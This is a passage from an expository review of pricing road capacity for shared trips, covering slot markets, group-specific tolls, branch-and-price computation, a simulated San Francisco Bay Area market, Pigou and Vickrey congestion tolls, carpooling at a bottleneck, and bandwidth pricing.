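2. Treat the slots as buyers and the agents as goods. Equal sharing disutility guarantees gross substitutes, so the agents fit into these slots without fractions, and the dual program gives a price for each route that has slots.
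3. On every route without slots, set a price as high as the value of the most valuable trip, so that no coalition could gain by taking it.

The shape of the network no longer matters, because the planner picks a set of slots. In the earlier theorem, the shape served only to guarantee that one set suited everybody.

In the Wheatstone example with three agents, the best whole allocation is worth 9 and uses the upper and lower routes. The planner therefore gives each of these routes one slot and the middle route none. Competition for the spare seat again makes both routes free and leaves each agent with a utility of 3, so the middle route must cost at least 1.6 to deter pairs. This charge in effect falls entirely on the cross-link, which has room for four vehicles but carries none.

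Market clearing ruled out a charge of this kind. Only a weaker version of that condition holds here, in which a route with an unfilled slot must be free. The charge is still useful, because a vehicle that took the cross-link would also use $e_1$ and $e_4$, which the other two vehicles need. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) uses a similar approach for traffic that flows continuously between several origins and destinations. Its proof adjusts the tolls so that any route through an unused edge costs a traveller at least as much as the routes people take.

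### What the planner has to know

The original market conditions guaranteed that any equilibrium had the highest possible total value. Route-specific prices do not guarantee this, because the proof works for any feasible set of slots, including inefficient ones. If the planner opened only the middle route, with one slot, two agents would travel, the third would stay at home, and the toll would be 7.6. With high enough prices on the other two routes, this is also an equilibrium in the weaker sense, but its total value is 7.6 instead of 9. The planner could also give no route any slots and set prices high enough that nobody travels.

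The old efficiency proof fails because its upper bound includes each edge's price times its capacity. If an empty link with room for four vehicles has a charge of 1.6, the bound is $9 + 4 \times 1.6 = 15.4$, too high to show that 9 is the best possible. The prices now only keep people in the trips the planner has chosen, and the planner has to find the best slots by other means.

That requires knowing the agents' preferences, which gives agents a new reason to lie. The truthfulness theorem applies only to series-parallel networks, where the greedy algorithm chooses the slots without using anyone's reports. On other networks, a report can change which routes the planner opens.

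The 2021 version of the Wheatstone example shows how an agent could exploit this. A journey is worth 5 to each agent on the middle route and 3 on the others. If all three agents report honestly, one pair takes the middle route and pays a toll of 10, so nobody gains anything. If one agent instead claims that a journey is worth 5 to it however long it takes, the upper and lower routes together appear to be worth $5 + 3 + 3 = 11$, so the planner opens those instead. They have a spare seat, so the agents' best equilibrium for these slots has no toll, and the agent who lied gets 3 instead of 0.

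A VCG payment calculated over every possible set of slots would deter this lie. The other two agents could have had 10 without the liar and now have 6, so the liar would owe 4 for a trip worth 3. But the routes are free, so this payment would have no toll to cover, and budget balance would fail. Outside the conditions of the truthfulness theorem, the planner may have to choose between truthful payments and payments that exactly cover the tolls.

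### Separate markets for different groups

When sharing disutilities differ, Amin and colleagues divide the agents into groups whose members have the same sharing disutility. The planner gives each group a whole number of units of capacity on each edge, and agents may share only with members of their own group. On a series-parallel network, each group's market then satisfies both conditions of the original theorem, so it has an equilibrium with edge prices. These prices are *group-specific*, meaning one group may pay more than another for the same edge.

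For the twelve agents on two parallel roads, the best allocation without mixed coalitions gives one road to the six tolerant agents and the other to four of the fussy ones, for a total of 658. Allowing mixed coalitions raises the best total only slightly, to about 659.17.

But the tolls differ a great deal, even though the two roads are identical. Two fussy agents have no seat and would take any that offered a gain, so the four who travel must pay the full 374 that their trip is worth. All six tolerant agents have seats, so each need pay only for the loss their presence causes the others. If one of them left, each of the other five would gain 1.5, so each must pay at least 7.5, and the toll for all six together can be as low as 45.

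Separation can reduce total value by much more than this. Suppose two identical roads each have room for one two-seat vehicle. Three easy-going agents each value the journey at 10 and lose 1 by sharing. One reserved agent values it at 12 and loses 3 by sharing. With separate markets, the best plan puts two easy-going agents on one road and the reserved agent alone on the other, for a total of 30, while the third easy-going agent stays home. If that agent could join the reserved one, everyone would travel and the total would be 36.

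In this example, a toll of 6 on each road supports the mixed allocation, with every agent paying 3 and keeping 6, so the authority does not need separate markets. Differences in sharing disutility do not always prevent an equilibrium, so the authority would do well to check the integrality gap before dividing agents into groups.

The same example shows why agents might misstate their group. In the easy-going market, three agents compete for two seats, so the toll is 18 and nobody gains. If one of them claims to be reserved, the planner puts that agent beside the reserved one, and each of the two pays 3 at the lowest tolls in that market. The false claim raises the agent's utility from 0 to $10 - 1 - 3 = 6$. It also raises the total to 36, because it avoids the ban on mixed coalitions, but other false claims could do harm. The truthfulness theorem does not rule out such claims, because it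 assumes that the platform already knows everyone's sharing disutility.

The groups also have to be fairly large. If no two agents disliked company exactly equally, every group would have one member, and nobody could share. In practice the authority would have to use a few broad classes, and the existence theorem would then hold only approximately. Amin and colleagues suggest that separate markets could correspond to different services, each with its own departure frequency and vehicle size. People could then choose a group by choosing a service, but the theory does not show that they would choose the one meant for them.

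Agents with different origins or destinations also belong to different groups. If the network is also not series-parallel, the planner chooses a number of slots for each combination of route and group, and each combination has its own price $\lambda_{r,i}$. The earlier existence proof applies to each group separately.

### Why the best slots are hard to find

Let $f_{r,i}$ be the number of slots on route $r$ for group $i$, and let $B_i$ be the coalitions that group can form. The planner wants to solve

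$$\max_{x,f}\ \sum_i\sum_{r}\sum_{b\in B_i} V_r(b)\,x_r(b)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{b\in B_i} x_r(b) \leq f_{r,i} \ \text{ for every } r \text{ and } i, \qquad \sum_i\sum_{r\ni e} f_{r,i} \leq q_e \ \text{ for every edge } e,$$

with no agent in more than one trip, every $x_r(b)$ equal to 0 or 1, and every $f_{r,i}$ a whole number.

This problem is *NP-hard*, so most computer scientists doubt that any method can always solve it in polynomial time. Such a method would also let us solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve that fast.

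The proof, which Amin and colleagues gave in 2023, uses a well-known hard problem called *edge-disjoint paths*. Given a network and $k$ pairs of places, the problem is to decide whether every pair can be connected by a route without any two routes sharing an edge. In the corresponding slot problem, each pair is the origin and destination of a group with a single agent. Every edge has room for one vehicle and a travel time of zero, and each agent gets a value of 1 from arriving. The highest total value is then the largest number of agents who can travel at once. It equals $k$ exactly when all $k$ pairs can be connected by routes that share no edge, so anyone who could quickly find the best slots could also quickly solve the edge-disjoint paths problem.

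This argument doesn't involve sharing, since every coalition has one member. The problem is hard because groups with different origins and destinations compete for the same edges. Amin and colleagues state that it is hard even on series-parallel networks. Their proof starts from an arbitrary network, so it supports this stronger claim only if the edge-disjoint paths problem is also hard on series-parallel networks.

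The proof does not show how hard the problem is when all agents make the same journey on a series-parallel network and differ only in their attitudes to sharing. The greedy algorithm still finds the right slots in that case, so the planner only has to decide which group gets each one.

### Branch and price

Amin and colleagues use *branch and price* to find the best slots. This method solves a relaxed problem that allows fractions, then removes the fractions step by step. It always finds the best answer but can take exponential time.

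The relaxed problem allows fractions of trips and fractions of slots. It has far too many possible trips to list, so the algorithm uses *column generation*, which considers only a few trips at first and adds others when they would help:

1. Solve the relaxed problem using a short list of trips. The dual program gives a utility for each agent and a price for each route and group.
2. For each route and group, build the coalition that would gain most at these utilities and prices, adding one agent at a time.
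3. If some coalition is worth more than its members' utilities plus the price of its route, add that trip to the list and solve again.
4. If there is no such coalition, the solution is the best of all fractional ones, including those that use trips outside the list.

The four agents at the bridge illustrate the search for new trips. If the list contains only one-person trips, the best total is 15, and the prices of 8 and 4 that support it leave A with a utility of 2 and B with none. A and B could share the fast route for a value of 16, which is more than $2 + 0 + 8 = 10$, so the algorithm adds this trip. It keeps adding trips until the total reaches 22.

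This quick search is reliable only because everyone in a group has the same sharing disutility. With mixed coalitions, it could miss the best one.

After solving the relaxed problem, the algorithm checks whether every number of slots is whole. If so, each group can fill its slots with whole trips, so the algorithm never has to deal with fractional trips directly. If some number of slots is a fraction, say 1.5, the algorithm creates two new problems, one with at most 1 slot there and one with at least 2. This rules out the fraction but keeps every whole-number solution. The main text of the published paper misprints the second limit as at least 1, which would not rule out 1.5, but the appendix has it right. The algorithm repeats these steps for each new problem and drops any whose relaxed total is lower than that of the best whole-number solution found so far.

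In the Wheatstone example, the relaxed problem has a value of 9.8 and gives half a slot to each route. The algorithm could split the problem by the number of slots on the middle route. If that route gets no slots, all three agents travel by the outer routes for a total of 9. If it gets at least one, a single vehicle on it blocks both outer routes and the total is 7.6. Both solutions use whole slots, so the best total with whole slots is 9.

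For the twelve agents, the relaxed total is 703, with the fussy group using one and a half roads, say all of the second and half of the first. If that group can't use the first road, the best total is 658. If it must have all of the first road, the relaxed total is still 703, so the algorithm has to split again, this time on the second road. Giving the second road to the tolerant group yields 658 again, and giving both roads to the fussy group yields 573.

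The dual program also shows where route-specific prices come from. For any route with slots, the price is

$$\lambda_{r,i} = \sum_{e\in r}\tau_e + \sigma_{r,i} - \delta_{r,i}.$$

The first term is the sum of edge prices. The surcharge $\sigma_{r,i}$ comes from upper limits on the number of slots, and the discount $\delta_{r,i}$ comes from lower limits. If the algorithm never has to split, both are zero and edge prices are enough. In the Wheatstone example, limiting the middle route to zero slots produces a surcharge of at least 1.6, which keeps pairs off that route.

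### A simulated market in the San Francisco Bay Area

Amin and colleagues applied the algorithm to morning traffic into San Francisco. Their network has six cities and the main highways between them. Agents travel to San Francisco from Oakland (162 agents), San Leandro (112), South San Francisco (60), San Mateo (57) and Hayward (54). The simulation covers 8 to 9 am in five-minute steps, and coalitions choose both a route and a departure time.

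The road capacities come from traffic flows measured by the California Department of Transportation's highway sensors. Amin and colleagues based the number of agents and their preferences on commuting and income data from the US Census Bureau and SafeGraph, a company that sells location data. They do not explain how the 445 agents relate to the far larger number of people who commute into San Francisco.

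They divided the agents from each city by value of time into low, medium and high, which gives 15 groups. The table shows the preferences they assigned.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 149 | 143 | 153 |
| Value of arriving | $30 to $70 | $80 to $120 | $180 to $220 |
| Value of an hour | $10 | $30 | $90 |
| Loss per companion | $0.25 with up to five people in the vehicle, $0.50 with six to ten | $2 with up to three people, $4 with four | $4 with two people, $8 with three |
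| Largest coalition | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Every agent wants to arrive by some randomly chosen time between 8:40 and 9:00 and loses $1 for each minute it is late. The loss from sharing does not depend on the journey's length.

The next table shows the results. Tolls are per vehicle, and payments are per person.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with one person | 18 | 23 | 137 |
| Vehicles with two | 5 | 39 | 8 |
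| Vehicles with three | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Vehicles with four | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| People per vehicle | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Median toll for a route | $3 | $4 | $8 |
| Median payment | $2 | $3 | $9 |
| Average payment | $1.81 | $2.64 | $7.38 |

The coalition sizes that the paper gives as percentages of each population must be percentages of vehicles. For the low group, the paper lists 29.5%, 8.2%, 50.8% and 11.5% for vehicles with one to four people, which correspond to 18, 5, 31 and 7 out of 61 vehicles. Those vehicles carry exactly 149 people, the size of the group. Read this way, the figures for the other two groups also match their sizes exactly. The paper is therefore slightly off when it says that 95% of the high group does not carpool. In that group, 95% of vehicles carry one person, but only about 90% of members ride alone.

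Read this way, the results show that all 445 agents travel, using 282 vehicles. That is 37% fewer than if everyone rode alone.

The paper's text gives average payments of about $2, $4 and $5, which differ from those in its table. The averages given here are from the table.

A member of the high group pays about four times as much as a member of the low group, and more of this difference comes from sharing than from the tolls. Payments within a vehicle add up to its toll, so the average toll is about $4.40 per vehicle for the low group and $7.80 for the high group, a ratio of about 1.8. The low group also has 2.3 times as many people per vehicle to split the toll.

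Much of this pattern follows from the assumed preferences. Two members of the high group lose $4 each by sharing, so they benefit only if the toll is above $8. The threshold is $4 for two members of the medium group and 50 cents for two members of the low group. The median tolls for the high and medium groups are exactly at their thresholds, while the median for the low group is six times its threshold. This helps explain why the low group shares most and the high group hardly at all. Income data may help estimate the value of people's time, but not how much they dislike company, and the paper cites no survey or record of actual carpooling to support these figures.

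The simulation shows that the method can handle several origins, several groups and a choice of departure times at once, at least with a few hundred agents. Amin and colleagues do not report how long the computation took, how many times the algorithm had to split the problem, or which of the possible equilibria their payments come from. The choice of equilibrium could matter a good deal, because for the four agents at the bridge, the same trips can yield total payments anywhere from 8 to 20.

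Giving each group its own market probably reduces sharing. A car from Hayward cannot pick up a passenger in San Leandro, and two neighbours with different values of time cannot ride together. Amin and colleagues do not report the total value of the outcome or compare it with the total under uniform tolls or no tolls. The simulation therefore does not show how much value group-specific prices add, or whether they are worth the trouble of sorting people into groups.

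*Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) compares uniform tolls with tolls that differ by value of time, for ordinary traffic without coalitions. It models the Bay Area's freeways as a network of 17 places, with three levels of value of time and a fixed number of travellers. If the authority can charge on every edge, both kinds of toll reach the lowest possible total travel time. But these uniform tolls collect the most revenue, and of the four schemes tested, only they did not reduce travel costs for every group compared with the existing $7 bridge tolls. The differentiated tolls also spread the costs more evenly.

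So the authority in their model needs differentiated tolls only for fairness, whereas with coalitions it may need them for an equilibrium to exist at all. Maheshwari and colleagues used the median income where people live as a stand-in for their value of time. An authority could check where someone lives more easily than how much they dislike sharing a car, but groups based on income would support an equilibrium only if people with similar incomes also had similar feelings about sharing.

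## How these prices relate to congestion pricing

The theory of charging vehicles for using busy roads is much older than the capacity market. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging people for the harm they do to others, which on a road means the delay each driver causes. In 1969 William Vickrey proposed a toll that rises and falls over the rush hour and replaces the queue. Under some conditions both theories give the same tolls as the capacity market, although neither involves sharing.

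### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

Suppose $x$ vehicles use a road, each takes $c(x)$ minutes, and every driver values a minute at $v$. One more vehicle adds $c'(x)$ to everyone else's journey, so Pigou's toll is

$$\tau = v\,x\,c'(x).$$

If there are 3,000 vehicles and one more adds a tenth of a second to each journey, the other drivers lose five minutes in total. If their time is worth 20 cents a minute, the toll is \$1. Drivers already take their own time into account, so with this toll they make only trips that are worth at least their full cost to everyone.

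This works if the authority calculates the toll at the efficient level of traffic. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) studies a toll that instead follows the current level. In its basic model, the whole population suffers a loss $l(s)$ when a share $s$ of it drives, so the toll is $l'(s)$. If each extra driver does more harm than the one before, the only equilibrium is efficient. But on some roads an extra car may do less harm once traffic is already bad. The toll is then low when the road is jammed, so people keep driving and the jam persists. The cost of this equilibrium can exceed the minimum by any factor.

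Babaioff and colleagues proved that no toll based only on the level of traffic can rule out such losses in general. If the most harmful extra driver does $H$ times as much harm as the least harmful one, a suitable flat toll keeps the total cost within $\sqrt{H}$ times the minimum. Under Pigou's toll, the cost can grow in proportion to $H$. They reached similar conclusions for travellers who can share cars and split the toll equally. The capacity market avoids this problem because travel time on its edges stays constant up to capacity and then rises steeply, so the harm from an extra vehicle never falls.

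### A toll that replaces a queue

Vickrey's model has a bottleneck, such as a bridge, that lets through a fixed number of cars a minute. Cars beyond that number wait, so the delay depends on when people travel as well as how many do. Ostrovsky and Schwarz use Vickrey's example, with the sums of money multiplied by ten for inflation.

Each morning 7,200 commuters pass through a bottleneck that can take 60 cars a minute. They would like to pass it at times spread evenly between 8:00 and 9:00, or 120 commuters a minute. A minute in the queue costs a commuter 20 cents compared with a minute at home. Each minute early costs 10 cents, and each minute late costs 20 cents.

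In equilibrium, nobody can gain by passing at a different time. Passing a minute later saves an early commuter 10 cents, so the wait must be half a minute longer to cancel the gain. It costs a late commuter 20 cents, so the wait must be a full minute shorter. The queue therefore shrinks twice as fast as it grows. Since 7,200 cars need 120 minutes to get through, the queue grows for 80 minutes and shrinks for 40.

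The commuters who wait longest are exactly on time, because otherwise they could pass slightly closer to their ideal time and reduce both their wait and their inconvenience. Two-thirds of the commuters pass before them, so their ideal time is two-thirds of the way through the hour, at 8:40. The queue therefore starts at 7:20, reaches 40 minutes at 8:40 and is gone by 9:20.

Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026), in *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, give a general formula for the longest wait. With $N$ commuters and a capacity of $q$ cars a minute, it is

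$$\frac{N}{q}\cdot\frac{eL}{e+L},$$

where $e$ and $L$ are the costs of being a minute early or late, as multiples of the cost of a minute in the queue. Here $e$ is 0.5 and $L$ is 1, so the longest wait is $120 \times 0.5/1.5 = 40$ minutes.

The average commuter waits 20 minutes, so the queue costs commuters $28,800. Two-thirds of them are early, by 20 minutes on average, and the rest are late, by 10 minutes on average. Being early or late costs them another $14,400. The total is $43,200, an average of $6 per commuter. Individual costs range from $4 for someone whose ideal time is 8:00 or 9:00 to $8 for someone whose ideal time is 8:40.

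Vickrey's toll at time $t$ equals the cost of the wait it replaces:

$$\tau(t) = c_W\,w(t).$$

Here $w(t)$ is the wait without tolls for someone who passes at time $t$, and $c_W$ is the cost of a minute in the queue. The toll starts at zero at 7:20, rises by 10 cents a minute to \$8 at 8:40, and falls by 20 cents a minute to zero at 9:20. Everyone passes at the same time as before, but nobody waits. The \$28,800 that commuters lost in the queue becomes toll revenue, while the \$14,400 cost of early and late arrivals remains.

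### When the tolls agree

The edge price in the capacity market has no formula in terms of delay, because at equilibrium there isn't any. It measures the value of a little more capacity. On a single road with room for $q$ vehicles, where everyone rides alone and $v_i$ is the $i$-th highest value that anyone places on the trip, the price can be anywhere in the range

$$v_{q+1} \leq \tau \leq v_q.$$

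A price in this range is low enough for $q$ people to travel and high enough to keep the next person off the road.

Vickrey's toll is an edge price if we treat the bottleneck at each minute as a separate edge with room for 60 cars. The toll is positive only while the bottleneck is full, and nobody can gain by changing times. Small (2015) points out in *The Bottleneck Model* that adding a constant to the toll at all hours would not change anyone's behaviour, because the number of travellers is fixed. Market clearing rules out such a constant because it requires a price of zero whenever the bottleneck has spare capacity, as it does before 7:20.

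The tolls also give the correct value of capacity. Adding up one toll for each minute of the rush hour gives about \$480, which is the marginal value each morning of letting one more car through per minute.

The existence proof of Amin and colleagues for several time periods assumes no penalty for arriving early, but here there is one. That assumption is unnecessary for a single bottleneck, because it has the same 60 slots a minute whoever is travelling. An equilibrium still exists if everyone has the same sharing disutility.

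Comparing Pigou's toll with Vickrey's takes more care, because a car's effect on other drivers depends on whether tolls have already removed the queue. In *Principles of Efficient Congestion Pricing*, Vickrey describes a choke point that is at capacity from 7:00 to 10:00. A car that passes at 7:10 may wait only five minutes, but it makes the queue one car longer until 10:00, which delays other drivers by a total of 2.83 vehicle-hours. By this calculation the earliest cars cause the most delay, yet Vickrey's toll for them is close to zero. The calculation holds the queue and everyone's schedule fixed. Once tolls have removed the queue, a car that passes at 7:20 takes a place that is worth almost nothing to anyone else.

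The two tolls do agree on average if we treat the whole rush hour as one road and let everyone adjust their schedule. Adding one commuter to the 7,200 raises the total cost of early and late arrivals by $6. The average commuter's own early or late arrival costs them $2, so the new commuter imposes the other $4 on everyone else. Vickrey's tolls also average $4. Small credits this result to Richard Arnott, André de Palma and Robin Lindsey, who proved it for commuters with the same ideal arrival time.

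Pigou's toll also approaches the edge price as capacity becomes a sharper limit. Suppose the delay on a road is $d\,(x/q)^k$, where a larger $k$ means that delay stays low until traffic is closer to $q$ and then rises more steeply. An extra car adds $k$ times as much delay to the other drivers in total as its own driver suffers. Let $P$ be the most the marginal driver would pay for an undelayed trip. At the efficient level of traffic, that driver loses $P/(k+1)$ to delay and pays the rest, $kP/(k+1)$, as a toll. As $k$ grows, traffic approaches $q$, the delay disappears, and the toll approaches $P$, the price that limits demand to $q$ places.

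### What fixed capacity leaves out

Traffic engineers often use $k=4$, in which case the marginal driver loses a fifth of $P$ to delay even with ideal tolls. Efficient tolls are also positive on a road with spare capacity, where market clearing requires a price of zero. The capacity market therefore undercharges on moderately busy roads unless the authority declares a lower capacity.

Passengers who share a car can split the toll but not the delay, so they save less by sharing than they would if the whole price were a toll. But each car they take off the road speeds up everyone else, even if the road is not full.

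Too many cars can also reduce a road's capacity, so that fewer get through. Jalota and colleagues note that Vickrey's model leaves out this effect, called *hypercongestion*. Access Magazine's *A Bathtub Model of Downtown Traffic Congestion* describes how, without tolls, too many people travel at the peak and overload the streets. Tolls can then increase the number of cars that get through, as well as replace a queue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz cite a 2018 paper by Jonathan Hall showing that tolls on some lanes of such a road can make every driver better off, even if nobody benefits from the revenue. Tolls cannot help drivers in this way when capacity is fixed at 60 cars a minute.

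### Carpooling at the bottleneck

Ostrovsky and Schwarz extend Vickrey's model by letting two commuters share a car. Each commuter who shares loses a fixed amount $\Delta$, whether driving or riding.

If everyone shared, 60 cars a minute would carry 120 people and there would be no queue. But without tolls, everyone drives alone, however small $\Delta$ is.

Without sharing, Vickrey's toll cuts the total cost from $43,200 to $14,400 because it replaces waiting with a payment, which is a transfer rather than a loss. But the toll equals the value of the wait it replaces, so commuters gain nothing unless the revenue benefits them.

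When people can share cars, tolls work differently from queues because passengers can split a toll, but each must sit through the whole wait. Sharing is worthwhile when it saves each person more than $\Delta$, so two people will share a car if the toll is above $2\Delta$. Higher demand then leads to fuller cars instead of higher tolls. With a queue, the wait keeps growing until enough people give up their preferred times.

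In the simplest version, the authority charges $2\Delta$ at all hours. Everyone shares and arrives at their ideal time, and there is no queue. Each commuter loses $\Delta$ by sharing and pays another $\Delta$ as their share of the toll. If $\Delta$ is \$2, the toll is \$4 and each commuter's cost is \$4. Commuters whose ideal times are 8:00 or 9:00 only break even, because their cost was already \$4, although Ostrovsky and Schwarz conclude that every commuter gains.

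This flat toll is not an equilibrium price in the capacity market. The road is empty before 8:00 and after 9:00, so the market clears only if the road is free then. The flat toll is also inefficient, because some people at the start or end of the hour should drive alone and arrive a little early or late.

If the last $\phi$ commuters before 9:00 drive alone, they need twice as much time to get through and arrive $\phi/240$ minutes late on average. At 20 cents a minute, this lateness costs $\phi^2/12$ cents in total, but not sharing saves $\phi\Delta$ cents. The net saving is greatest when $\phi = 6\Delta$. At the start of the hour, being early costs half as much as being late, so twice as many people, $12\Delta$, should drive alone.

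If $\Delta$ is \$2, then 2,400 people should drive alone between 7:40 and 8:20, and 1,200 between 8:50 and 9:10. The other 3,600 should share cars between 8:20 and 8:50. The optimal toll rises by 10 cents a minute from zero at 7:40 to \$4 at 8:20, stays at \$4 until 8:50, and falls by 20 cents a minute to zero at 9:10. The toll is positive only when the road is full, so it is an edge price for each minute.

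The next table gives the costs per morning. The last column includes tolls, and the others do not.

| Policy | Early or late arrival | Queue | Sharing | Total | Average cost to a commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls, sharing possible or not | $14,400 | $28,800 | 0 | $43,200 | $6.00 |
| Vickrey's toll, no sharing | $14,400 | 0 | 0 | $14,400 | $6.00 |
| Flat toll, Δ = $1 | 0 | 0 | $7,200 | $7,200 | $2.00 |
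| Flat toll, Δ = $2 | 0 | 0 | $14,400 | $14,400 | $4.00 |
| Flat toll, Δ = $3 | 0 | 0 | $21,600 | $21,600 | $6.00 |
| Optimal toll, Δ = $1 | $900 | 0 | $5,400 | $6,300 | $1.88 |
| Optimal toll, Δ = $2 | $3,600 | 0 | $7,200 | $10,800 | $3.50 |
| Optimal toll, Δ = $3 | $8,100 | 0 | $5,400 | $13,500 | $4.88 |

(In their text, Ostrovsky and Schwarz give \$3.00 as the average cost with the optimal toll and $\Delta = \$2$. The \$3.50 in their table is correct.)

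The optimal toll makes every commuter better off by at least \$4 minus $\Delta$. For example, someone whose ideal time is 8:00 used to pass 40 minutes early, at a cost of \$4. If $\Delta$ is \$2, that person now passes 20 minutes early and pays no toll, so the cost falls to \$2. For someone whose ideal time is 8:40, the cost falls from \$8 to \$4.

Commuters would gain even if the authority set higher tolls. Pairs exactly fill the road between 8:20 and 8:50, so higher tolls could support the same trips. With $\Delta = \$2$, the toll at 8:40 could rise to \$8 before people started to change their plans. Even at the highest of these tolls, every commuter would be \$2 better off than in the queue. In the four-agent example, by contrast, sharing at the highest tolls could leave some agents worse off than not sharing at the lowest.

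### Why comfort lengthens the queue

Traffic jams can get longer when self-driving cars let passengers work or sleep while they wait, so these cars may not make jams as harmless as some people hope. Ostrovsky and Schwarz tested this by raising the value of a minute in the queue from zero to 4 cents, which lowers the cost of waiting from 20 cents a minute to 16. Waiting must still cost $8 to discourage people from passing at 8:40, so the wait grows from 40 minutes to 50.

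The rush hour still lasts from 7:20 to 9:20, and everyone passes at the same time as before. The average wait rises from 20 to 25 minutes, and the total from 144,000 to 180,000 minutes. At 16 cents a minute, the queue still costs $28,800, so the longer wait cancels the gain. Small makes the more general point that the total cost of congestion in the basic bottleneck model doesn't depend on the value of time.

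A single commuter with a self-driving car would gain, because the queue would still be 40 minutes long at its peak and would cost that commuter only $6.40. The gain disappears once everyone has a self-driving car. This result covers only time in the queue, so passengers would still enjoy the rest of the journey more. It also holds only if waiting in the car is still worse than being at work early, which is worth 10 cents a minute. Otherwise, people would have no reason to leave earlier to avoid the queue.

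Tolls eliminate the queue, so comfort in it no longer matters. Self-driving cars could still help by making sharing easier. For example, Ostrovsky and Schwarz noted in 2018 that a detour inconveniences passengers less if nobody has to drive. A lower $\Delta$ would save commuters money, unlike more comfort in an unpriced queue.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that being late costs as much as waiting. Small reports that researchers often assume, based on his 1982 estimates, that a minute late costs twice as much as a minute of travel. With that figure, the formula gives a longest wait of 48 minutes instead of 40, and sharing with optimal tolls benefits everyone as long as $\Delta$ is below \$4.80. The limit in the original example is \$4, above which nobody would share, so the original figures slightly understate the case for tolls and sharing.

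A more important assumption is that all commuters value their time equally. If they don't, Vickrey's toll has winners and losers even without sharing. Replacing a 40-minute wait with an $8 toll hurts someone who would pay only $4 to avoid the wait and helps someone who would pay $16. Ostrovsky and Schwarz argue that carpooling would help price-sensitive people by giving them an affordable way to travel at the times they prefer. That is plausible, but people with little money to spare may also have work hours or locations that make sharing difficult.

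Tolls can also improve the order in which people travel. When there is a queue, commuters who especially dislike waiting travel near the start or end of rush hour, even if they also strongly dislike being early or late. Small explains that an optimal toll instead moves people to those times if they don't much mind being early or late. This lowers the $14,400 cost of being early or late, which tolls alone don't change when commuters are identical.

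Commuters in the example are also unusually flexible. Someone who passes early, for instance, is indifferent between that time and 7:20. In *Inframarginal Travelers and Transportation Policy*, Hall (2024) added travellers who strictly prefer their own departure time and found that this typically changes the optimal toll by at least 25%. An authority should therefore not rely on the exact tolls from a simple bottleneck model.

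Commuters who can't share a car may still gain when others do. Suppose half of the commuters, evenly spread over the hour, can share at a cost of at most $1 each, and the others must drive alone. The pairs travel at their ideal times, and there are 5,400 cars instead of 7,200. With fewer cars, the rush hour lasts 90 minutes and the toll peaks at $6 instead of $8. Each solo driver is $2 better off than in the original queue.

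The limit of two people per car is also not essential. Suppose three people can share and each still loses only $\Delta$. Thirty cars with three people and thirty with one would then carry 120 people a minute. A toll of $1.5\Delta$ per car supports this, because each person in a full car loses $\Delta$ and pays $0.5\Delta$, while someone alone pays $1.5\Delta$. Everyone therefore bears $1.5\Delta$, compared with $2\Delta$ with pairs.

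But the existence theorem of Amin and colleagues does not cover this case, because the second companion adds no disutility. Some people can then be left over, as in the example with 101 commuters. This hardly matters with 7,200 commuters, but it could matter on a small network. If $\Delta$ grows with each companion, a third passenger joins only at a much higher toll.

Finally, the example gives commuters no other way to travel, but Jalota and colleagues add a train that never gets delayed. If the train costs a commuter \$5 more than an undelayed drive, the queue can never cost more than \$5, because people would switch to the train. For the same reason, nobody would pay a toll above \$5. The train thus limits the toll much as sharing does, except that train passengers leave the road. The toll that raises the most revenue in their model has the same flat top as the optimal toll with sharing.

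Jalota and colleagues also ask how much an authority loses by keeping the toll constant. In simulations based on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and New York City, the constant toll that raised the most revenue usually raised 80 to 90% as much as the best varying toll. Total travel costs were at most 8 to 25% above the minimum. In the carpooling example with $\Delta = \$2$, the flat toll's total cost is a third above the optimum. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Ostrovsky and Schwarz count only the costs of limited capacity, while Jalota and colleagues include the ordinary cost of the journey.

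### Bandwidth in communication networks

Engineers face a similar problem when many users send data over links of limited capacity. In 1997 Frank Kelly of Cambridge proposed a simple market for bandwidth, which Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, describe and analyse. Each user $r$ offers to pay $w_r$ for the use of a link with capacity $C$. The price per unit, $\mu$, and user $r$'s allocation, $d_r$, are

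$$\mu = \frac{\sum_r w_r}{C}, \qquad d_r = \frac{w_r}{\mu}.$$

If the link has 100 units and two users offer \$6 and \$4, the price is 10 cents per unit and they get 60 and 40 units.

Kelly proved that this allocation has the highest total utility if each user treats the price as given and values each extra unit no more than the one before. Each user then buys bandwidth until another unit is worth $\mu$, so no transfer between users could raise the total. The price rations a fixed capacity, as an edge price does. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) studied rules by which senders raise their rates gradually and cut them sharply during congestion. They proved that the rates settle around an optimum that is *proportionally fair*, meaning that no change could give some users percentage gains that add up to more than the others' percentage losses.

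Existence is much easier to guarantee here than in the capacity market because users can divide their data among routes in any proportions. There is therefore no integrality gap, and the network can have any shape. Users also do not form coalitions, because two users cannot fill the same unit of bandwidth the way two people can share a car that takes up one unit of road. A higher price makes users send less data, whereas a higher toll can lead people to travel together without giving up their trips.

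Kelly's result requires users to ignore their own effect on the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis asked what happens when they take it into account. A large user then offers less, because a higher offer would raise the price of every unit that user buys. For every user who gets some bandwidth, the condition for equilibrium changes from $U_r'(d_r) = \mu$ to

$$U_r'(d_r)\Big(1 - \frac{d_r}{C}\Big) = \mu,$$

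where $U_r'(d_r)$ is the value of one more unit to user $r$. Someone with a tiny share of the link behaves almost as before, but someone with half of it stops buying when another unit is still worth twice the price.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that this reduces total utility by at most 25% from its highest possible value, provided that nobody's utility is negative when they get no bandwidth. In their worst case, one large user values each unit at 1 and a great many small users value it at about 0.5. If the large user got the whole link, which has capacity 1, total utility would be 1. But the large user holds back and gets only half the link, which yields 0.5, and the small users get about 0.25 from the other half, for a total of about 0.75.

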